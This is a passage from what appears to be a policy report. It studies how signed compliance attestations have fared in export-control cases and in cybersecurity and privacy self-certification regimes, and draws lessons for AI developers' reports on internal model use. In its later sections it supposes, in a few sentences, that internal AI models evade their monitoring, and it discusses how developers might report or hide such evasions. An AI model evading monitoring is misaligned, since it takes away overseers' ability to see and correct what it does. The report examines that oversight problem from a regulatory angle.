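Buyers' lies played little part in two of the largest recent export cases against American companies. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling Huawei more than 7.4 million drives without a license. The sales, made between August 2020 and September 2021, were worth over $1.1 billion. The Commerce Department had extended its rules to some foreign products made with American technology. Seagate decided that its drives weren't covered because it considered only the last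 stage of manufacturing, but Commerce said it should have considered the whole process.

Seagate's sales to Huawei were no secret. Seagate had said publicly that it didn't think it needed a license, its two competitors had stopped selling to Huawei, and Republican Senate staff published a report on the sales in 2021. If Seagate's general counsel had signed a statement that the company was complying with export law, the statement would have been sincere but wrong. The threat of prison might have encouraged the signer to get a second opinion, but asking the Commerce Department in writing whether the sales needed a license would have been more useful.

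Between 2015 and 2021, Cadence, which makes software for designing chips, sold hardware, software and other chip design technology to a Chinese military university. The Commerce Department had blacklisted the university over its work on supercomputers, which the department linked to nuclear weapons. The orders were in the name of an alias, Central South CAD Center, but some Cadence employees knew who the real customer was. In 2025 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy and agreed to pay more than $140 million in combined criminal and civil penalties.

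Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was and hid it from colleagues, including the compliance staff. A sales manager told others to use the alias in English and the university's real name only in Chinese characters. An American executive could therefore have certified these sales honestly. If the sales manager had been required to sign a sub-certification, the choice would have been to admit the truth or lie, though someone willing to use a cover name for years might well have lied.

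### Servers staged for inspectors

The most elaborate deception in these cases allegedly took place in warehouses in Southeast Asia. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges in March 2026 against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan business; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

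Prosecutors say a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, many of which went on to China. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that about $510 million worth left in roughly three weeks in spring 2025. A logistics firm allegedly repacked the servers in unmarked boxes.

The group then had to account for servers that were no longer there. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies. According to the indictment, one auditor was away, staying with a buyer. In December, on the eve of a Commerce Department inspection, Sun and others were recorded using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers. Sun allegedly posed as an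 assistant at the buyer's law firm and answered questions during the visit.

Rubenfeld (2026), in *Deception, ‘dummy servers’ enabled Supermicro AI diversion scheme, US alleges*, reports that prosecutors describe repeated deceptions of both the company's compliance staff and American officials. If the allegations are true, the buyer's associates lied, and the compliance staff were mostly victims.

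The courts have settled only part of this. Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). One count was for deceiving the American authorities and another was for obstructing justice (ServerNews, 2026, *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA*, in Russian). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

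Counting servers by their serial-number stickers still relies on the word of whoever attached the stickers. Inspectors would have done better to switch some of the machines on. If a tenth of the 2,107 servers had been dummies, testing 30 at random would have had about a 96% chance of exposing at least one. An auditor of internal AI use could similarly run a few models chosen from the company's list, instead of reading the company's description of them.

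In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over related shipments, alleging that 74 of 130 servers entered China. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) quotes a report that the defendants include an Nvidia senior manager and two Super Micro employees, and that the group allegedly helped forge documents.

### What an end-user certificate is worth

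A simpler case shows how little effort a false certificate takes. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two US Citizens Charged* alleges that a defendant named English tried to buy servers in October 2023, supposedly for a company in Thailand. The sale fell through after the chipmaker couldn't verify that the chips were going there. In April 2024, English allegedly tried again on behalf of a second Thai company, ordering 500 servers and signing an End User Certification that named that company as the end user. That deal also failed.

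English's signature doesn't seem to have been much of an obstacle. The chipmaker's own attempt to confirm the buyer's story did help with the first order, and it came months before anything would have shipped.

Some of the other alleged fronts would have looked suspicious to anyone who checked. EconoTimes describes a Tampa case in which the supposed buyer of Nvidia processors was Janford Realtor, a property firm that, according to prosecutors, had never completed a real-estate deal. In Houston, a warehouse allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a company that didn't exist. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports the arrest of another company owner, whose case is at an early stage.

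After Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling crackdown, the law-firm note *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, on Mondaq, advised sellers to consider asking for end-user certificates even from buyers in the United States. It also told them to strengthen their other checks. That second step is more important, because a certificate helps a seller show that it asked and a prosecutor show that the buyer lied, but does little to establish where the chips will go.

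### Nvidia and Megaspeed

The unresolved dispute over Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, is the clearest example of how much less a seller can know than officials want to know.

In the official timeline from the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (Wong, 2026) reports that the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related firms in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. A blacklisting is a judgment about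 risk and doesn't establish that anyone committed a crime.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 advanced Nvidia chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Nvidia had also given American officials a count of the chips Megaspeed bought through Nvidia's hardware partners, and Bloomberg found that the count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told the US government that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

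Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections and takes export law seriously. CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to House committees on December 1. In his prepared statement, he said it was his "belief" that Nvidia had complied with export law and that, "to the best of my knowledge," Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the committee's Republican majority said Huang couldn't recall or didn't know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, or how many chips it had sold to the company. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang had acknowledged under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, after denying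 it in earlier statements.

Huang repeated the admission in public two days later, telling senators that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He attributed the problem to companies further down the supply chain that buy or rent from Nvidia's customers. A Justice Department official told *Newsweek* that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

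Nothing on the public record shows that Nvidia lied. It may have been deceived, or it may not have asked enough questions, and the missing 50,000 chips are consistent with either. If the count was wrong and Nvidia gave it to officials during an investigation, section 764.2(g) might allow a civil penalty without proof that anyone knew the count was wrong, though a criminal prosecution would require much more.

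Jensen Huang also qualified his statement with "to the best of my knowledge" without telling lawmakers how much Nvidia knew. They would have learned more from a list of the warehouses Nvidia's staff had entered, with the date of each visit and the number of chips counted.

Commerce can make it harder for an exporter to claim ignorance by sending it an "is informed" letter, which formally warns it that it needs a license to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says it never received one about Megaspeed, and Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, has asked Commerce for a list of all such letters issued since January 2025. A regulator that suspected a developer's summary was wrong could similarly write to the officer who signed it.

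### Who misled whom

The cases differ in who knew the truth, so the same signature requirement would have affected them differently.

| Case | Did the person making the statement lie? | What exposed the problem | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | No; the company misread the rule | Its own public position, competitors' opposite decision and a Senate staff report | $300 million settlement in 2023 |
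| Cadence | Staff in China hid the customer's identity from compliance colleagues | A federal investigation | Guilty plea in 2025 |
| Thai end-user certificate | Allegedly yes | The chipmaker couldn't verify the buyer in an earlier order | Charges filed |
| Super Micro servers | Allegedly yes; the company's inspectors were allegedly deceived | Evidence includes a recording and surveillance images | One guilty plea; one defendant denies the charges; one at large |
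| Nvidia and Megaspeed | Not established | Commerce's monitoring, Malaysian trade records and reporters' calls to data centers | Investigation continues; no finding against Nvidia |

Almost all of this evidence came from outside the seller or from people who had to move heavy equipment. Malaysian customs officials recorded Megaspeed's imports because the chips physically entered the country. If Megaspeed had developed an AI model and used it improperly on its own computers, customs officials would have had no import to record.

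### How often officials look

BIS can send officers to see whether goods are where the buyer said they would be. In recent years it has made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 of these end-use checks a year. It handled about 38,000 license applications in fiscal year 2023, so even 1,500 checks would equal only about 4% of that number. American companies export around $2 trillion in goods a year, most of which needs no license. As of 2024, BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad.

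The officers choose suspicious cases, so a smuggler's chance of a visit is above average. But during a visit, officers see only what is there that day. Officials inspected Megaspeed in June 2025, and the imports that Bloomberg found arrived that November.

Prosecutors have become more active. The Commerce and Justice departments say that 17 people have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration, and that export penalties have increased eighteen-fold since the previous one. In November 2026 Commerce announced that it would require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. This will produce many more signed applications, and it could make enforcement worse if the number of inspectors doesn't grow with them.

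Nvidia's technical alternative, Fleet Intelligence, is meant to verify the identity and location of chips after they leave the company's immediate customers. Huang told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it. If they accept it, officials could use location data from the chips themselves and rely much less on buyers' signed certifications.

### Rewards for reporting yourself

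BIS also encourages exporters to report their own violations. Its rules count a voluntary disclosure in a company's favor and a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation against it. BIS must receive the disclosure before the government learns of the problem from another source and opens an inquiry. The company's senior management must have full knowledge of the disclosure and authorize it, so executives can't later say it was sent without their knowledge.

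A company that finds a serious violation notifies BIS quickly and then has 180 days to submit a full report. It can combine minor violations from the same quarter into one short report. AI regulators could copy this arrangement almost unchanged, since it would let a developer report a suspected evasion of its monitoring before it understood exactly what had happened.

Disclosing a violation roughly halves the starting civil penalty. For a serious violation involving a $10 million shipment, the maximum penalty is $20 million, and disclosure would reduce the starting penalty to at most $10 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, a company facing those penalties would confess only if it thought its chance of being caught was at least 50%.

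In practice, confessing is usually much cheaper. BIS receives a few hundred disclosures a year and has said that only about 3% led to a civil penalty over several years. With a 3% chance of paying $10 million, the expected cost of confessing would be $300,000, so confessing would make sense once the chance of being caught passed 1.5%. Companies with serious violations probably can't count on such good odds, because many of the disclosures concerned paperwork errors. BIS can also still refer a disclosed case to prosecutors.

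The Justice Department also rewards disclosure. Under its corporate enforcement policy, it generally declines to prosecute only if a company comes forward and cooperates. In June 2026 it declined to prosecute the German engineering company Bosch, two of whose subsidiaries had apparently supplied Huawei in violation of the same type of rule that Seagate broke. According to CM Trade Law's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), this was the division's first such decision under the policy, and Bosch settled with Commerce the same day. Cadence, which didn't disclose its violations, was criminally convicted.

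These incentives work partly because a customer, a shipping company, a competitor or a foreign customs officer could report an exporter first, and the exporter would then lose the credit for reporting itself. A developer that hides a problem with an internal model mainly risks being reported by its own employees.

### What carries over to internal AI use

Several features of export control would suit AI reports. The duty to correct earlier statements is probably the most useful, because a developer can change how it uses a model at any time. Penalties that grow with the size of the transaction would also help. Internal use has no sale price, but a legislature could tie the penalty to the cost of the computing power involved, as SB 1047 would have done. Regulators could also offer lighter reporting to developers that accept inspections and, as Commerce does with validated end-users, withdraw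 it without first having to prove that anyone lied.

The physical checks used in export control are harder to apply to AI development. Chips have a location, so inspectors can check whether a data center that claims to hold 2,000 servers has 2,000 working ones. People can fake this, but they need a warehouse and a supply of dummy servers, which leave evidence. A developer, however, can start a thousand copies of a model and delete them the same day. Officials could count the developer's chips and still not know whether they were used to answer customers' questions or train the next model. The only detailed record of that use may be the company's own logs.

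The seller, buyer and shipper in a chip sale also all keep records, which investigators can check for discrepancies. When a developer uses its own model internally, it is both the supplier and the user. If it rents computing power, the cloud provider can confirm how much it used, but usually not what it used it for. Developers that own their data centers don't have even this outside record.

An attestation about internal AI use would therefore at first resemble Part 6 of the visa form more than a chip license. The penalties for lying in Part 6 are already severe, so raising them probably wouldn't help much. Someone who understood the technology would have to read the answers and occasionally visit the company to see which systems its employees could open.

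## What happened when companies attested to their own security and privacy practices

American officials have asked tens of thousands of companies to vouch for their own cybersecurity and privacy practices, which are almost as hard for outsiders to see as internal AI use. The results have varied widely. Defense contractors have paid millions of dollars over false security scores, but the government doesn't seem to have penalized anyone over a similar form it required software makers to submit until January 2026.

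### Defense contractors grade themselves

Many defense contractors keep sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings, on their own computers. The Pentagon requires them to protect it with 110 security controls from a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. Since late 2020, contractors have had to score themselves against the standard and enter the result in a Pentagon database. A company starts with 110 points and loses up to five for each control it lacks, so scores can go as low as −203. It also enters the date by which it expects to reach 110.

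The Pentagon already had reason to doubt what contractors told it about their security. In 2019 its Office of Inspector General picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the security controls at nine of them. Contractors did not consistently implement the required controls, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026). Nine companies are too few to show how common the problem was, but the finding led the Pentagon to plan a certification program.

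A company's own score can be far too high. LOGZONE, a logistics company in Alabama, gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021. Government assessors scored it −170 in 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026). It had lost 280 of the 313 points a company can lose.

LOGZONE is probably an extreme case. An annual survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, gives a broader picture. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the average self-assessed score rose from −25 in 2022 to +51 in 2026. But the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 94% in 2024 to 65% in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026).

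CyberSheath gains business when contractors doubt their scores, so these figures deserve some caution. Still, the average score in 2022 was negative, so many contractors were evidently willing to report that they were doing badly when the Pentagon had set no general minimum score. Scores then rose as the Pentagon prepared to make a good score a condition of winning contracts. Security probably improved, but contractors also had more to lose by reporting a low score.

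### A certification program and its suspension

The Pentagon responded to unreliable scores with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which it began phasing into contracts in November 2025. The program adds an officer attestation to the self-assessment. Every year, a senior company representative, whom the rules call the affirming official, must affirm that the company meets the requirements and will continue to meet them. A company with at least 88 points can get a conditional status for 180 days while it fixes its less serious gaps.

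The program's second phase, due to start on November 10, 2026, would also have required many contractors to have a private assessor confirm their scores every three years. The Department of War suspended that phase on July 13. Its *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and said the program was driving innovative companies out of defense work. Troutman (2026), a law firm, cites a Small Business Administration estimate that certification can cost a small company about $593,800. According to Byte Back (2026), a second memo required contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from solicitations and existing contracts.

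The outside assessments had other problems. GAO found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that nobody at the Pentagon was checking whether the program's accreditation body authorized only qualified assessors.

More than half of the 1,100 responses to the Pentagon's request for comments supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026), which isn't surprising since they came from contractors affected by the program. By late October, the Pentagon's reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes (Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026)). Until the Pentagon decides what to do, it is relying on self-assessments again, along with a limited number of checks by its own assessors.

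The cost objection would be much weaker in AI. For a developer just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, $593,800 is about 0.1% of annual revenue. But AI legislators should expect similar political pressure. Outside checks cost companies far more than signatures do, so companies will ask to remove the checks first.

### The False Claims Act settlements

Contractors who inflate their scores have more to fear from the False Claims Act than from CMMC. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A contractor can violate the law by billing the government while hiding that it hasn't met the contract's security terms. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so the government doesn't have to prove a deliberate lie. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance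 Scrutiny* points out that the government also doesn't have to show that hackers got in. An insider who sues on the government's behalf usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

Recent settlements with defense contractors include:

| Contractor | Settlement | Main allegation | Who raised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | $4.6 million, March 2025 | Kept a score of 104 on file for nearly a year after a consultant put it at −142 | An insider's lawsuit |
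| Raytheon and Nightwing | $8.4 million, May 2025 | Used a system without the required controls on 29 contracts | A former engineering director |
| Aero Turbine and its private equity owner | $1.75 million, July 2025 | Lacked required controls | The companies themselves |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | $875,000, September 2025 | Reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that didn't exist | Two members of the university's cybersecurity team |
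| Swiss Automation | About $420,000, December 2025 | Failed to protect technical drawings | A former quality control manager |
| LOGZONE | $507,144, June 2026 | Billed the Navy without meeting its security requirements | Government assessors |

Honeywell Aerospace also agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026 over one business unit's security, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*. None of these cases went to trial, so no court has ruled on the allegations.

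Insiders raised four of the six cases in the table. The MORSECORP insider received about $851,000, or 18.5% of the settlement. Aero Turbine and its owner came forward themselves. In LOGZONE's case, the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* credits the government's own assessment. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) says the settlement papers name no whistleblower.

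The MORSECORP case is the most useful one for AI, because the company's original score may have been an honest mistake. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* describes it as the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score after an outside assessment came in lower. An AI developer could easily be in the same position if a new test contradicted last quarter's summary. The consultant's report also became the best evidence against the company that had paid for it, which gives cautious competitors a reason not to hire a consultant.

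A buyer can inherit this liability. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a settlement in which the company that had acquired a contractor's cybersecurity business became responsible for the earlier violations. That is useful for enforcement in an industry where companies often buy each other.

The penalties may still be too small. LOGZONE received about $682,000 under its two contracts and paid back roughly three-quarters of that in its settlement. Contractors in the CyberSheath survey budget an average of $155,204 a year to comply with the Pentagon's rules. If LOGZONE had avoided spending that much a year from May 2021 to March 2025, the period of its alleged violations, it would have saved about $595,000, more than it paid to settle. A company of its size would probably have spent less than the average, and it also had legal bills and a damaged reputation. Even so, it's far from clear that the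 company lost money by reporting a perfect score.

There have also been very few cases. GAO estimates that the defense industry has about 200,000 companies, though many handle no sensitive information. In a later special report, the DoD Office of Inspector General said it had supported five investigations of suspected fraudulent attestations since 2022.

In all of these cases the organizations paid, not the people who had submitted the scores. CMMC's annual affirmation may change this by giving investigators a named person to start with. Prosecutors have begun to charge individuals over false security claims, though not necessarily the most senior ones. In December 2025 they charged a former product manager at a large government contractor with fraud, alleging that the manager had misled federal customers about a cloud platform's security and hidden its weaknesses from outside assessors.

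### New York's certificate and its alternative

Since 2017, New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) has had a cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. The regulation requires specific measures, such as multifactor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way when they log in. Each April, companies must certify that they complied during the previous year.

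Since 2024 the company's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer have both had to sign. This makes it harder for the executive who controls the budget to leave the risk with the person who runs security. It works less well at a small insurance agency, where one person may do both jobs. *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, a guide for members of the trade association Big I New York, says that person has to sign in both spaces. Companies must keep the records behind the filing for five years.

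The same amendments gave companies a lawful way to admit failure. BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It* explains that under the old rule, a company that found any violation, however minor or quickly fixed, could not certify compliance for that year. Read literally, the rule would have barred many well-run companies from certifying, and it gave them a reason to certify anyway. Now a company can certify "material" compliance or file an acknowledgment of noncompliance. The acknowledgment, signed by the same two people, must identify every section the company materially violated, describe how serious each violation was, and either give a timeline for fixing it or confirm that the company already has.

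DFS has penalized several companies for improper certificates:

- Residential Mortgage Services paid $1.5 million in 2021, after DFS examiners came across a breach that the company had never reported.
- National Securities paid $3 million the same year. It had certified compliance for 2019 without fully setting up multifactor authentication, and hackers had broken into employees' email accounts.
- Carnival, the cruise company, paid $5 million in 2022. It was licensed to sell insurance in New York and had suffered four security incidents in about two years. DFS found that its certificates for several years had been improper.

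Each penalty also covered other violations, so it's hard to tell how much the false certificate added to the amount. The certificates were easy to disprove because the regulation names the measures a company must have. An investigator who finds an email system without multifactor authentication doesn't have to argue about whether the company's security was reasonable.

New York's DFS usually discovered a false certificate only after hackers had exploited the missing control. A company that lacks multifactor authentication but hasn't been breached may certify falsely for years, unless examiners happen to visit. AI regulators could do somewhat better by rereading a developer's earlier summaries whenever it reports an incident, but they would still be reacting after something had gone wrong.

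Lawyers at Cooley warn that the people who sign could be personally liable for a false statement to DFS, but in the three cases above, the companies paid. A company that files an acknowledgment admits in writing that it broke the rules, and filing doesn't give it amnesty. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, companies will file one only if DFS treats those who admit a violation more leniently than those it catches. New York's RAISE Act for AI developers includes neither the signatures nor the acknowledgment.

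### Mark Zuckerberg's quarterly certificates

In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of breaking an earlier promise about users' privacy. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order requiring its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that its privacy program complied. The company's compliance officers must also sign, and only a committee of independent directors can remove them. The FTC said a false certification would expose Zuckerberg and the officers to individual civil and criminal penalties. James Kohm, who ran the agency's enforcement division, told reporters there was no way Zuckerberg could "bury his head in the sand" (Michigan Public 2019).

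The text of the order is more forgiving. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Zuckerberg signs "on behalf of" the company and certifies two things about the quarter:

- The company has a privacy program that complies with the order "in all material respects."
- The company isn't aware of any material noncompliance that it hasn't corrected or disclosed to the FTC.

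When Zuckerberg signs, he may rely solely on his own knowledge, sub-certifications from staff who run the program, and his review of certain internal reports. If the staff signed false forms and the reports left out a problem, he could sign a false certificate and still have done everything the order requires. He would have much less protection if one of those reports described the problem, because he has to review them. To close this gap, an AI law could require the signer to question the staff directly or test a few of their claims.

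The second statement lets the company admit failure. If Facebook found a serious violation in May and told the FTC, Zuckerberg could truthfully make that statement in July.

The order puts more weight on an outside assessor, who must examine the privacy program every two years for 20 years. Facebook chooses the assessor with the FTC's approval. The assessor can't rely primarily on managers' assertions and must explain what evidence supports each finding. Facebook may not misrepresent any material fact to the assessor, a prohibition that the July 2026 FRONTIER Act lacks.

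The assessor has mattered more than the certificates so far. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the order and of misleading parents about who could contact their children through its Messenger Kids app. The FTC cited the assessor's finding that the privacy program had several gaps and weaknesses, and proposed to stop Meta from profiting from minors' data. Meta called this a political stunt and sued to block it. The FTC did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certificate, and no such case has become public since.

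Some evidence suggests that the prospect of personal liability worried Facebook. Shareholders sued its directors in Delaware, alleging that they had paid the FTC more than necessary so that the agency wouldn't name Zuckerberg as a defendant. The directors denied wrongdoing and settled in July 2025, just after the trial began. If the shareholders were right, the directors used company money to protect the chief executive from the kind of liability that is supposed to make certificates credible.

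### Twitter's engineers

Twitter's experience shows what can happen when the people who run a compliance program leave. In May 2022 the company paid $150 million to settle charges that it had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided for security. It had also falsely claimed to comply with Privacy Shield, a program under which American companies certified their own handling of Europeans' data. A new FTC order required Twitter to review the privacy risks of new products and submit to outside assessments.

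Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. Two weeks later, its chief information security officer, chief privacy officer and chief compliance officer resigned, reportedly the day before a compliance report to the FTC was due. The Verge published an internal message in which a company lawyer warned that engineers would now have to "self-certify" that their work complied with the FTC's rules, and that this would put them at great personal and legal risk. Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told staff that compliance was the company's obligation and that employees wouldn't go to jail over it.

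Asking engineers to sign for their code is reasonable in itself, because they know what it does. But these engineers would have been certifying compliance with a legal order that few of them had studied, under pressure to release products quickly, and after the people who could have advised them had left. A chief executive could then have relied on their forms. An AI law that allows sub-certifications should at least require the company to tell the regulator when someone in a key compliance role resigns.

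Employees were still a useful check. In a 2024 letter to the House Judiciary Committee's chairman, FTC chair Lina Khan wrote that Musk had told staff to give outside writers full access to the company's internal systems, which would likely have broken the order. Longtime security employees gave the writers more limited access instead. These employees had not signed an attestation themselves, but they knew from the order what the company had promised.

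### The software attestation form

In 2020 hackers broke into several federal agencies through an update to SolarWinds software. The Biden administration responded in 2022 by telling agencies to obtain a self-attestation from software producers before using their products (*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026)). The cybersecurity agency CISA published a standard form in 2024. The company's chief executive, or an employee authorized to bind the company, had to sign it. The form included a warning that a willful falsehood could violate section 1001, the general federal law on false statements.

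The signer attested to practices such as using multifactor authentication in the systems where the company builds its software and checking that software for vulnerabilities. Some items were much vaguer. In one, the company attested to a good-faith effort to keep trusted supply chains for its source code, which almost any company can claim to have made. A company that couldn't attest to a practice could describe what it did instead and submit a plan for fixing the gap.

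Nobody routinely checked the answers. In his last week in office, in January 2025, President Biden ordered CISA to validate a sample of the forms against technical evidence and encouraged officials to refer failures to the attorney general. President Trump removed those instructions in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), the Trump administration also dropped a plan to write the form into federal purchasing rules, which many in the industry took as a sign that the administration disliked the form.

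The secure software attestation mandate ended on January 23, 2026. White House budget director Vought (2026) called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* and wrote that it "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments." Vought also objected that it kept agencies from developing their own requirements and ignored the risk of insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the attestation form. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a "one-size fits-all" approach.

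This is much the same complaint that Krawiec made about cosmetic compliance. It is hard to judge whether it was fair, because the government withdrew the form without publishing any evidence of how many attestations were false. The government could have learned a good deal by checking 50 of them.

### Why some false statements came to light

The four regimes differ in ways that help explain their records:

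| | Pentagon scores | New York certificate | Facebook order | Software form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How specific are the practices? | 110 listed controls | Many named measures | Mostly a general program | A short list, partly vague |
| Is the government a paying customer? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Can insiders earn a reward? | Yes | No | No | Yes, in principle |
| Lawful way to admit failure | Low score with a target date | Acknowledgment of noncompliance | Disclosure to the FTC | Plan to fix the gap |
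| Who checks? | Government assessors, for a few companies | Examiners, mostly after breaches | Outside assessor every two years | Nobody routinely |
| Known penalties for false statements | Several | Several | None | None |

The software form is the hardest case to explain. Software makers were selling to the government, so the False Claims Act could apply and insiders could sue for a reward, just as they can at defense contractors. A case that didn't involve the form shows that this was possible outside the defense industry. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software while claiming that the software met security standards. The former employee who sued received $1.9 million.

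Part of the reason may be that the form was mandatory for less than two years. Whistleblower lawsuits under the False Claims Act often remain secret for longer than that while the government investigates, so some may yet emerge. But the Pentagon's scores also give an insider much better evidence than an opinion that the company's effort was halfhearted. An employee who has seen a consultant's report of −142 can compare it with the company's own score of 104.

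Allowing companies to admit failure makes it easier to punish those that lie. A contractor that falsely claimed a score of 110 could have reported −170 and a date for improving it, so it can't easily argue that the rules forced it to lie. Allowing admissions also gives officials better information from honest companies, at least while admitting failure has few consequences for them. The Pentagon learned more from contractors' scores in 2022, when the average was negative, than it would have from a form on which everyone ticked "yes."

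The False Claims Act could apply to AI developers without new legislation, because federal agencies buy their models. An agency could write into a contract that the developer must report accurately, every quarter, whether its internal models have evaded monitoring. A developer that hid evasions and kept sending invoices would then risk triple damages, and the engineer who logged the evasions could sue for a share. But the agency would have to enforce the term, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that continuing to pay a contractor in full despite knowing it has broken a requirement is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. Developers could also refuse to sell to the government on those terms, and an agency that depends on their models might drop the requirement.

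## Can a statement about internal AI use be provably false?

A penalty for false statements matters only if an enforcer can show that the statement was untrue, which depends heavily on the kind of claim the company made. Government assessors could show that LOGZONE's perfect score was wrong because the score stood for 110 listed security controls, each of which they could check. Most statements about internal AI use are harder to disprove.

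### Facts, procedures and judgments

Companies can make three kinds of claim about internal use:

- A record of fact describes something that did or didn't happen, such as "this model ran without live internet access in October." A single log entry showing a connection to an outside website would refute it.
- A claim of procedure is that the company followed a rule, often one it wrote itself, such as its frontier AI framework. An enforcer has to establish what the rule required as well as what the company did.
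- A judgment is an assessment, such as "the risk from internal use is low." Later events rarely settle whether it was right. A year without a disaster is consistent with a serious risk, and a disaster is consistent with a careful estimate of 1%.

Some claims look like facts but contain a judgment. "No model evaded its monitoring" depends on what counts as evasion, and "we tested the model thoroughly" depends on what counts as thorough.

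SB 53 mostly requires developers to describe procedures and judgments. A framework is a set of procedures, and the summary on internal use must report risk assessments but need not include any particular facts.

Perjury law works best on statements about recorded facts, and even then it covers only what the speaker literally said. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had held one for about six months, but didn't mention that he had also held a personal account. The Supreme Court overturned his perjury conviction because his answer was misleading but true. An officer who swore that "models in our main research cluster have no internet access" might have the same defense if models elsewhere had access. SB 53 covers misleading statements as well as false ones, so it could apply here, but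 its penalty is a fine on the company.

### When an opinion can mislead

American securities law has well-developed rules on statements of opinion. The leading case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015), which concerned the registration statement that a company files before selling shares. Omnicare, a supplier of drugs to nursing homes, had written that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

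The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But Justice Elena Kagan's opinion for the Court described three ways in which a statement of opinion can still create liability:

- The speaker doesn't actually hold the opinion.
- The sentence includes a false fact. Kagan's example was a company that believes its televisions have the best resolution because it uses a technology its competitors lack, when it has no such technology.
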